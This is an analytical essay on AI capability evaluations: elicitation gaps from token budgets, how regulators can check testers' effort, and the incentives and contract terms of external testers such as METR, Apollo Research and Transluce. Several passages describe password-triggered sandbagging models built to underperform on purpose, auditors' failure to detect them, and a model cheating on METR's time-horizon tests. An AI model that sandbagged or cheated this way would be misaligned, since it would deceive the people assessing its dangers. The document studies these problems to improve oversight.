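Even when a model often runs out of tokens, the tester may not have set the token limit too low. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the hacking tasks it failed. A much higher limit barely raised its success rate, so the model had probably been using its tokens on approaches that didn't work.

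Wallace and colleagues had better reason than most to conclude that their model was incapable. Besides the extra training, they tried three other ways of improving its hacking score, and none added more than four percentage points. They still listed ways they might have fallen short, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and a lack of specialist hacking software. A tester can make incapability more likely by ruling out other explanations for a low score, but can't prove it, because there could always be another explanation left to check.

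*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can recognise a model that underperforms on purpose. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

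The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but was still right about only two models in five, which is worse than guessing. One training technique restored the full ability of both sandbaggers with only a single correct example of the task. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

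The technique worked only when the example came from the task on which the model was sandbagging, so a tester has to suspect the right ability beforehand. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-trained model may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms without being deliberately trained to. A sandbagging model could fool an honest tester working for an honest developer.

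### How much testers have missed

Researchers knew about large elicitation gaps before the current generation of models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in which elicitation affected the results on some tasks far more than the model's version did.

Larger token budgets have only recently begun to make much difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains that many older models soon got stuck, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

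AISI researchers then ran a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same scaffold and ten attempts at each task. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added.

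| Test | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from submitting more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
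| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

These averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The study also counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. That is a fair measure for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but it overstates what someone would get from a model whose answers they can't check. When the models weren't told whether they were right, answering repeatedly raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 points instead of 25.2.

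However, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any test. They describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out. Someone who tailored the scaffold to one test would presumably do better.

The gaps are widest in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on two ranges, found gains of up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with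 no sign of levelling off and no special skill needed from the person running the model.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI calculates that hacking ability has grown about 60 percent faster over the past year when measured at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the same budget from year to year will therefore miss more of what models can do each time. Keeping the budget fixed can still be reasonable because it lets readers compare results over time. AISI gave this reason in May 2026 when it reported hacking results with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it stated that the cap understated what the models could do.

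These runs are affordable, at least for AISI. At a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. But the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. If each doubling added four points, going from 40 to 60 percent would take five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. The cost of effort, E(p), therefore rises unusually steeply here.

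### What an outsider can check

**Hours** are easy to record but are a poor guide to p, because two testers who work the same hours may have very different chances of finding anything. Taylor and colleagues' second team spent 160 person-hours and was right about one model in five. Training on the single example that restored the sandbaggers' full ability would have taken a small fraction of that time.

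**Computing spend** is harder to fake because the developer's servers can count the tokens. High spend shows that the model had room to work, which many older tests did not give it, but not that the tester used that room well. For example, the model in the joint exercise that kept running out of tokens would have run up a large bill.

**Transcripts** are the richest record. AISI's testing produces thousands of them, and its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) presents early results from studying them systematically. A reader can see whether the model refused, gave up or had a broken tool. A regulator could read a random sample, much as the repeat inspectors in Gujarat checked a fifth of the readings. The sample could mislead if the tester had withheld some runs, so the regulator would want the developer's own count of the runs to check that none were missing.

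**Whether scores still rise with effort** is the most useful check, because it partly removes the need to know how hard the tester worked. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the tester stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 40 percent at 5 million tokens and 41.5 percent at 10 million. That is about 5 points per tenfold increase, and they treat the remaining growth as weak only when it is below 1 point. By this rule, all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

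A flat curve shows only that the method in use has leveled off, and a different prompt or scaffold may level off at a different score. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points, but submitting more than one answer added 14.2. A tester who allowed only one answer could present a flat curve and miss that gain.

**A second team's rerun** with the same settings can show that the first team reported honestly. A second team that chooses its own methods can also help estimate how much both teams missed. Suppose each team gets a model to solve 30 of 100 tasks, and 18 of those tasks are solved by both. The second team has found 60 percent of what the first team found. If the teams' methods are unrelated, each has probably found about 60 percent of what the model can do. That would mean the model can solve about 50 tasks, of which the two teams together have found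 42.

But AI testers read the same papers and use many of the same tools. Two teams using the same scaffold might have 27 tasks in common. The same calculation would then give an estimate of 33 solvable tasks, all of which the teams had found. The search would look complete because the teams, like the two inspectors described earlier, had looked in the same places.

None of these checks can reveal a method that nobody tried. Judging a tester's ideas means comparing them with better ones, and a regulator that had better ones could run the test itself. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after their release. Such a discovery proves that the earlier test missed something, but the successful method may not have existed at the time. A regulator that wants to punish testers for misses would have to decide which misses a careful tester could have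 avoided.

### What happens when the regulator asks for records

Some work leaves records and some doesn't, so a regulator will be tempted to demand more of the work that does. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) studies this problem in American government agencies and the courts and White House officials who review their rules. A reviewing court can see whether an agency built a detailed record and answered objections, but it is much worse at judging the quality of the underlying analysis. It can only uphold the rule or strike it down. Both sides want good rules, but the agency alone bears the burden of the work.

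The same model fits a tester and a regulator who decides whether to accept the test. In this illustration, o is the number of days spent on recorded work, such as runs and write-ups, and u is the number spent on unrecorded work, such as thinking up new methods. The quality of the test is

10(√o + √u)

so both kinds of work matter and each brings diminishing returns. The tester's cost is 5(o + u)²/108, which comes to 15 for 18 days and about 34 for 27 days. Given o, the tester chooses u so that

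5/√u = 5(o + u)/54

The left side is the quality gained from slightly more unrecorded work, and the right side is its cost. Each recorded day raises the cost of every further day, so the tester cuts back on unrecorded work. Suppose the regulator accepts only tests it expects to reach a quality of 68.

| | Recorded days | Unrecorded days | Quality | Quality minus the tester's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
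| Tester chooses freely | 9 | 9 | 60 | 45 |
| Regulator requires 23 recorded days | 23 | 4 | 68 | 34 |
| The same 27 days, split evenly | 13.5 | 13.5 | 73 | 40 |

The requirement raises the quality from 60 to 68. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that quality always rises when the requirement changes what the agency does without deterring it from acting altogether. They also prove that the resulting mix of work is wasteful. The tester now spends 27 days to reach 68, when about 23 days split evenly would have been enough. Both sides would prefer the even split, but the regulator can't check that the tester has kept to it.

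The waste can also stop a test from happening. If the tester has other work worth 40, it will decline a test worth 34. An even split would have been worth about 43 to the tester and would also have satisfied the regulator.

The easiest way for an AI tester to satisfy a demand for documented effort is to use more tokens. A regulator that requires long runs and performance curves that level off will probably get them, and they will be useful because short runs have missed so much. But testers may then spend less time considering whether the model would do better with a different tool.

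The example assumes that the tester cares about the quality of the test for its own sake. A tester who cared only about getting the test accepted would do no unrecorded work, and 23 recorded days would then produce a quality of only 48. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson also assume that neither kind of work makes the other much more productive. If one does, a demand for records can increase both. Having to explain every failed run might well give a tester ideas, so a demand for written diagnoses may do less harm than a demand for hours or tokens.

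Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that agencies in their model have no reason to hide their work, so forcing them to disclose it achieves little. Making disclosure easier or giving the overseer more expertise helps more. A regulator whose staff had themselves tried to draw out models' capabilities could recognise good work in a transcript that a lawyer couldn't assess. AI testers, however, may have a reason to hide their methods, which is to stop developers from training models to pass.

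### What the standards require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. They may also use other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

The Code's chapter on safety and security commits companies that sign it to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They have to minimise the risk that testers elicit too little or that the model deceives them. They also have to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and test it with the kinds of tools it will have in normal use. Test teams, including outside ones, should get suitable access to the model, which can mean the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long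 and repeated runs. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time for most of the risks it covers.

Much of this can be checked. An official can count the days and find out which version the testers received. It is harder to check whether the testing was "state of the art". The Code defines the term as the forefront of research and gives examples of techniques, such as prompting, scaffolds, tools and extra training, but it doesn't specify how much of each is enough. Companies must describe their tests to the EU's AI Office if it asks, including the strategies behind them, but the summaries they publish need only describe the results at a high level. When a company hires outside testers, it may take their word that they have enough staff.

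Under the Code, a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the testers' permission. This stops the company from learning the questions, but it also means the regulator may have no other record of the runs to check the tester's against.

AISI's protocol is more specific about method. Its researchers have to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They write up both positive and negative results so that colleagues don't repeat experiments. A list of failed ideas is about the closest thing to a record of how inventive a tester was, and a regulator could learn a lot from one. But AISI describes these reports as a way to share knowledge internally, and leaves the more creative parts of elicitation to "evolving norms".

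Developers' safety policies can be vague about resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 75 percent for matching its elicitation to the efforts of likely attackers. The policy named techniques such as extra training and teams of cooperating models, but lost marks for not specifying what resources it assumed attackers had or how much computing the extra training used.

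*Restricting the Model, Missing the System (2026)* argues that a developer should publish its results as a lower bound on what the model can do and disclose the elicitation conditions. AISI asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and observed in March 2026 that only some did. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing stops enabling a model to do harder tasks.

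### What test reports disclose

Some recent reports describe the tester's access in detail. In June 2026, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold. METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

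A reader can use such a list to see which steps of a search were possible, but it helps less in judging the result. METR began measuring the model's time horizon, but the figure depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. Another competent team with the same access could have made different choices and reported a different number.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That presumably left too little time for anything that required weeks of extra training.

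*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. The public seldom sees the contracts that give outsiders deeper access, and developers can influence the timing and scope of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they don't think is feasible yet.

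Some access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. A team inside the company may be able to compare its results with those of the developer's engineers, who have usually had longer to learn what the model can do. If the engineers got more out of the model, the testers would learn of some methods they had missed.

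## What rewards and pressures AI testers face

A testing team inside an AI company may learn a great deal about the company's models, but whether it searches hard and reports what it finds depends on its incentives. The factory inspector's choices likewise depended on the reward R for a finding, the penalty M for a miss, and the value to her of whatever the factory would offer for her silence. An AI tester faces something like each of these, mostly in forms other than money.

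### Who pays

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and tokens. It asks for donations instead. In a progress report, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026.

Other testers accept payment from the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors, through direct payment or free use of its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the results.

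The largest commercial arrangement is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits there is no settled system for funding such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

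When an AI developer chooses and pays its tester, the arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its auditor. METR refuses payment, but the developer still chooses its tester, and the experiment on supplier audits suggests that this choice matters more than the payment.

### What a finding earns and a miss costs

A tester paid a flat fee, whatever the results, has no financial reason to search for dangers. Flat pay still makes sense, because much of what testers report is judgment that nobody can fully check, and a bounty for each danger found would tempt them to exaggerate.

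Testers gain attention, a reputation for skill and perhaps more donations from a finding only if they publish it. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself were confidential.

Such a veto makes a side deal unnecessary, because the developer can stop a report without offering anything in return. It also makes the tester search less. Suppose a tester has the factory inspector's search costs and values publishing a finding at 80, and half of all models have something to find. The tester searches with effort 0.4, and in a hundred models it finds and publishes twenty dangers. If it expects the developer to block half of its findings, each is worth only 40 on average, so it searches with effort 0.2 and finds ten, of which about five are published.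 OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such reviews.

No published arrangement appears to penalize a tester financially for missing an ability that a model has. The tester mostly risks its reputation, and even that damage may be small, because it can reply that whoever found the ability later used a new method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without them, it's hard to say what a careful tester would have found. A nonprofit that raises a few million dollars a year also has little to lose compared with the harm that a dangerous model might do.

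A false alarm probably hurts a tester more than a missed problem does, and sooner. The developer knows its own model, will dispute the claim at once, and can remember it when deciding whom to invite next time. This would give an unsure tester a reason to choose milder wording.

### What a developer could offer besides money

Access is the most valuable thing a developer can offer a tester. Testers need the company's permission to examine a leading American model before its release. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it wrote twelve of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download the weights.

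Access, unlike the factory's bribe, can also be worth more to the tester than it costs the developer. Letting a tester examine the next model might cost the developer 10 in staff time and security precautions and be worth 50 to the tester. That makes k equal to 5, compared with 0.8 for the bribe. The developer can offer only limited access, but a small concession may outweigh a modest reward for reporting.

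Developers and testers also deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain a side deal without court enforcement. A tester on a short pilot that will lead to a larger project if all goes well has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if nobody has offered or threatened anything. In that case there is no side deal for an investigator to uncover.

A job with a developer is another possible reward, since developers and testers need people with the same skills. Che's argument about regulators applies here too, so a tester who hopes to be hired may search harder to show their skill. Some developers might be more impressed if the tester published a damaging finding, and others if the tester reported it privately.

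A developer can also buy the tester. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down and later became one of its outside assessors.

Friendships can influence testers even when nobody offers them anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would often have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have dated or lived with. The essay also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic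 can revoke any authority METR has.

### Is there evidence of suppressed findings?

There is no public evidence that an AI tester has hidden a finding, or agreed not to look for one, in return for anything. The argument that this could happen rests on incentives and on what supervisors have done in other fields. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a tester who agrees in advance not to look has no hidden finding for anyone to discover.

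Some evidence points the other way. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since.

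Five months later, Anthropic gave METR far closer access than before. In this case, at least, an unfavourable review did not lead the company to drop its tester. However, the review was fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate, since METR accepted the overall conclusion. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of that tolerance.

The closest thing to a documented case of softening is in a developer's own report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two and said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.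 Nobody hid a finding, but the public learned how close the estimate was to two only because an outsider had read the private version and was free to comment on it.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly at the level of its own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

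Close access helps testers find problems. A team that can ask an engineer why a test failed doesn't have to spend a week working it out. Apollo Research also argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release, and a tester who sees only the finished version cannot study them. In the terms of the factory example, close access turns the tester from a stranger into a familiar inspector, and E(p) falls.

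The same access may also make a side deal easier to reach. People who share an office can come to an understanding without writing anything down, and they expect to deal with each other again, so k rises. In the earlier comparison, a state that placed a high value on findings still did better with the familiar inspector, but it could pay her enough to refuse bribes. Nobody pays METR for findings, so publicity and its own sense of purpose have to outweigh the greater temptation to collude.

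Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. METR meets the first condition more easily than the second, because it takes no fee but can't do this work without Anthropic's equipment and permission. Bank examiners also work in the bank's offices, but they are there by law and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

METR's publication rights with Anthropic are stronger than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

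These terms make it hard to suppress a conclusion, but evidence is easier to remove. Anthropic had broader redaction rights for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covering any non-public information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

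Redaction turns hard evidence into soft information for readers. METR saw data inside Anthropic that it could not have invented, but the public has to take METR's word that the data exist and support the conclusion. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to share the unredacted report but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

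Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since some of the redacted information really is secret. Testers can limit the damage if they have the right to say when a redaction mattered. This works particularly well if every report states whether any did, because readers would then notice if the statement were missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opened with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it.

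### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in November 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot program as much more restrictive than the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

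The table compares the arrangements whose published terms are most detailed. The terms for Apollo Research come from its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from the passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour |
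| Length | Not fixed in the announcement | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the developer can remove | Material in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
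| What the tester can say about it | Whether the redactions were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

**Scope** limits help the search when they let a small team concentrate on one question. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. But the developer agreed to the boundary, and a tester who accepts a narrow scope in exchange for access has made something close to a deal before the search begins. Unlike a secret deal, these scopes are public, so readers can see that a report of no problems in one training run does not cover another.

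OpenAI decides whether to grant **requests for more access**. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good defence against a deal not to look for problems, because an outsider can compare the published requests with the risks that matter and notice what Transluce never asked for.

**Staff approval** lets OpenAI screen Transluce's team for security risks and conflicts of interest. A developer could use the same power to keep out the person most likely to find problems. Gujarat's reformers assigned auditors at random to prevent this kind of selection, but that would be hard in AI testing because so few people are qualified.

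Talking with employees is one of the best ways to learn where to look. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of information an outsider could not have found alone. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to attest, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

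**Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models**, which is probably the term that favours OpenAI most. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, so its search can cover the internal-only stage, which Apollo Research considers especially dangerous. The public will read only about models that OpenAI has released. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. The ban is therefore suppression by open agreement if the principal is the public, but not if the principal is the committee.

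**Delays** give a developer time to fix a problem before it becomes known. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI included this among its principles for outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on publication and disclosure periods. A delay can reduce the temptation to collude. If a fix halves the damage a report does to the developer, F falls from 100 to 50, and the most the developer could pay for silence is worth 40 to the tester instead of 80.

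However, a delay also creates a period when only the tester and the developer know about a finding, which is when collusion after the search happens. A fixed delay would limit this better than one the developer can extend. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also separates two kinds of flaw. Developers get advance notice of serious security holes that have a feasible technical fix, much as in ordinary cybersecurity. Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into the other group, where the case for waiting is weaker.

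Unlike the other testers, Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. If so, OpenAI is the principal as well as the agent, and it has good reason to want Goodfire to search hard. The public benefits if OpenAI acts on the results, but people outside OpenAI can't treat Goodfire's silence as a report that it found nothing.

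### Testers who care about the answer

Many people who test AI models do it because they fear what the models might do. They could reply that they need no reward, and that a theory of corrupt factory inspectors doesn't fit them. The model can include this. Let v be the value that a tester places on getting a dangerous finding reported, quite apart from any payment. It adds to R in both conditions:

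E′(p) = q(R + v)

R + v ≥ kF

In the baseline, a tester with v = 80 and no reward searches at 0.4 and refuses any bribe to hide a finding. So the reply is correct, at least here, because enough concern does everything that a reward does and the principal doesn't have to pay for it.

Concern, like a reward, has less effect when dangers are rare. If one model in ten has a dangerous ability, the same tester's search effort is only 0.08. A dedicated tester could reasonably decide that its time would do more good elsewhere, and to an outsider this would look the same as shirking.

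A private fix also lowers v. Suppose the developer's offer to repair the problem privately satisfies three quarters of the tester's concern. The tester then loses only 20 instead of 80 by keeping silent, so a bribe worth 80, or access worth 50, is more than enough to keep it silent. The tester may believe that it has done its job, since the model is safer. But the public still doesn't know that the danger arose, and other developers can't check their own models for it.

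Concern can even make a tester easier to influence, because access is worth more to a tester who wants to use it well. Suppose a tester believes it would lose the chance to examine later models if it made a damaging report. Each later test is worth qpv − E(p) to it, if it can report freely. The last column shows how many such tests are worth as much as reporting its current finding.

| Concern v | Search effort p | Value of each later test | Later tests that equal one finding |
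|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 8 | 10 |
| 160 | 0.8 | 32 | 5 |

A tester with v = 40 would give up a finding only for access to more than twenty models. One that cares four times as much would do so for access to more than five, and its motive would be the mission rather than money.

That reasoning is flawed because access is valuable only if the tester reports what it finds later, and those reports would put its access at risk in the same way. A tester should be able to see that access is worthless if it always stays silent. The temptation is therefore strongest when one finding looks like an exception, so embarrassing to the developer that it seems better to let it go and keep the relationship. A published commitment to report everything, made before any finding exists, would help a tester resist.

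The public also cannot observe v. A tester's past actions, such as METR's critical review, may suggest that it cares. But a principal who relies on concern alone cannot tell when that concern is gone, and the commercial firms now entering the field may never have had as much.

### Proposals for auditors and what the law requires

Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would change several of these incentives. Testers would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. This would make the promise of a job worth less and so lower k, but the cooling-off period might also keep out the people who know the systems best, as rotation does in other fields. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors also cover conflicts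 of interest and cooling-off periods.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. This part of the proposal is the most relevant to shirking. If the body repeated some tests, it would raise d, the chance that a miss is discovered, and losing accreditation would be the penalty M. Unlike a fine, that penalty would work against a nonprofit with little money. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that some regulators receive full, unredacted reports, which would give the evidence to a principal other than the company.

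Another recommendation is legal protection for good-faith testers who follow best practices. This would make searching less risky by reducing the threat of legal action from developers. Protection that went too far would also remove the penalty for a careless search, and Brundage and colleagues say it must not create a gap in liability. None of these proposals would pay testers more for finding something, so their motive to search would still come mostly from reputation, concern and the threat of losing accreditation.

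The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but developers can do this themselves. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to using qualified outside testers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They also promise not to retaliate against outsiders who test released models in good faith. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

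California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how much outside testers were involved with each new model. A developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In 2024 the state legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on disclosure by developers and takes effect in January 2027.

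These duties and fines all fall on developers. None of the three laws makes a tester liable for missing a dangerous ability. A developer could perhaps sue a careless tester for breach of contract, but developers have the least reason to complain about a report that finds nothing dangerous. Voluntary promises fill part of the gap. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

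### Why tolerating deals is a bad bargain here

In some earlier models, tolerating bribery can make sense because bribes can motivate an inspector to search and deter factories from dumping. By the same reasoning, it might seem that AI regulators could accept some cosiness between testers and developers, since it persuades skilled people to do the testing and developers to give them access.

The deterrence half of this argument depends on the bribe hurting the agent. The bribe-seeking inspector in the baseline cost a dumping factory 40 on average, but a developer that pays with access costing it 10 would expect to lose only 4. The same high k that makes access attractive to a tester keeps the developer's loss small. There may also be little to deter, because a model, like the factory's cracked tank, can be dangerous without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. A developer chooses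 how carefully to build its safeguards, so some deterrence is possible, but that is a small part of what the public wants from a test.

The public mainly wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because someone has to decide whether to release it. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and that releasing a safe model benefits the public by 100 while releasing a dangerous one harms it by 500. If the company releases every model, the public gains an average of 90 per model from the safe ones and loses 50 from the dangerous ones, for a net benefit of 40. An honest tester who finds 80 percent of the dangerous models, and whose findings keep them off the market, raises the net benefit to 80. A tester who searches just as hard but takes payment to hide every finding leaves it at 40.

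In that last case, the developer does learn of the danger, and if it fixes the danger, the deal does less harm than the figure suggests. But the company deciding whether to fix it has just paid to keep it quiet, and a fix to one model does not help anyone else who needed the warning. Software companies can't patch against a hacking ability they have not heard of, and a rival developer may be training a model with the same ability.

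Che argues that bargains to keep findings quiet sometimes fail, so the public gets a few reports without paying for them. This argument applies only weakly to AI testing. With factories, a few reports are better than none, and the next inspection may catch the rest. With a dangerous model, the finding that the developer would work hardest to keep quiet is also the one that would be worst for the public to miss.
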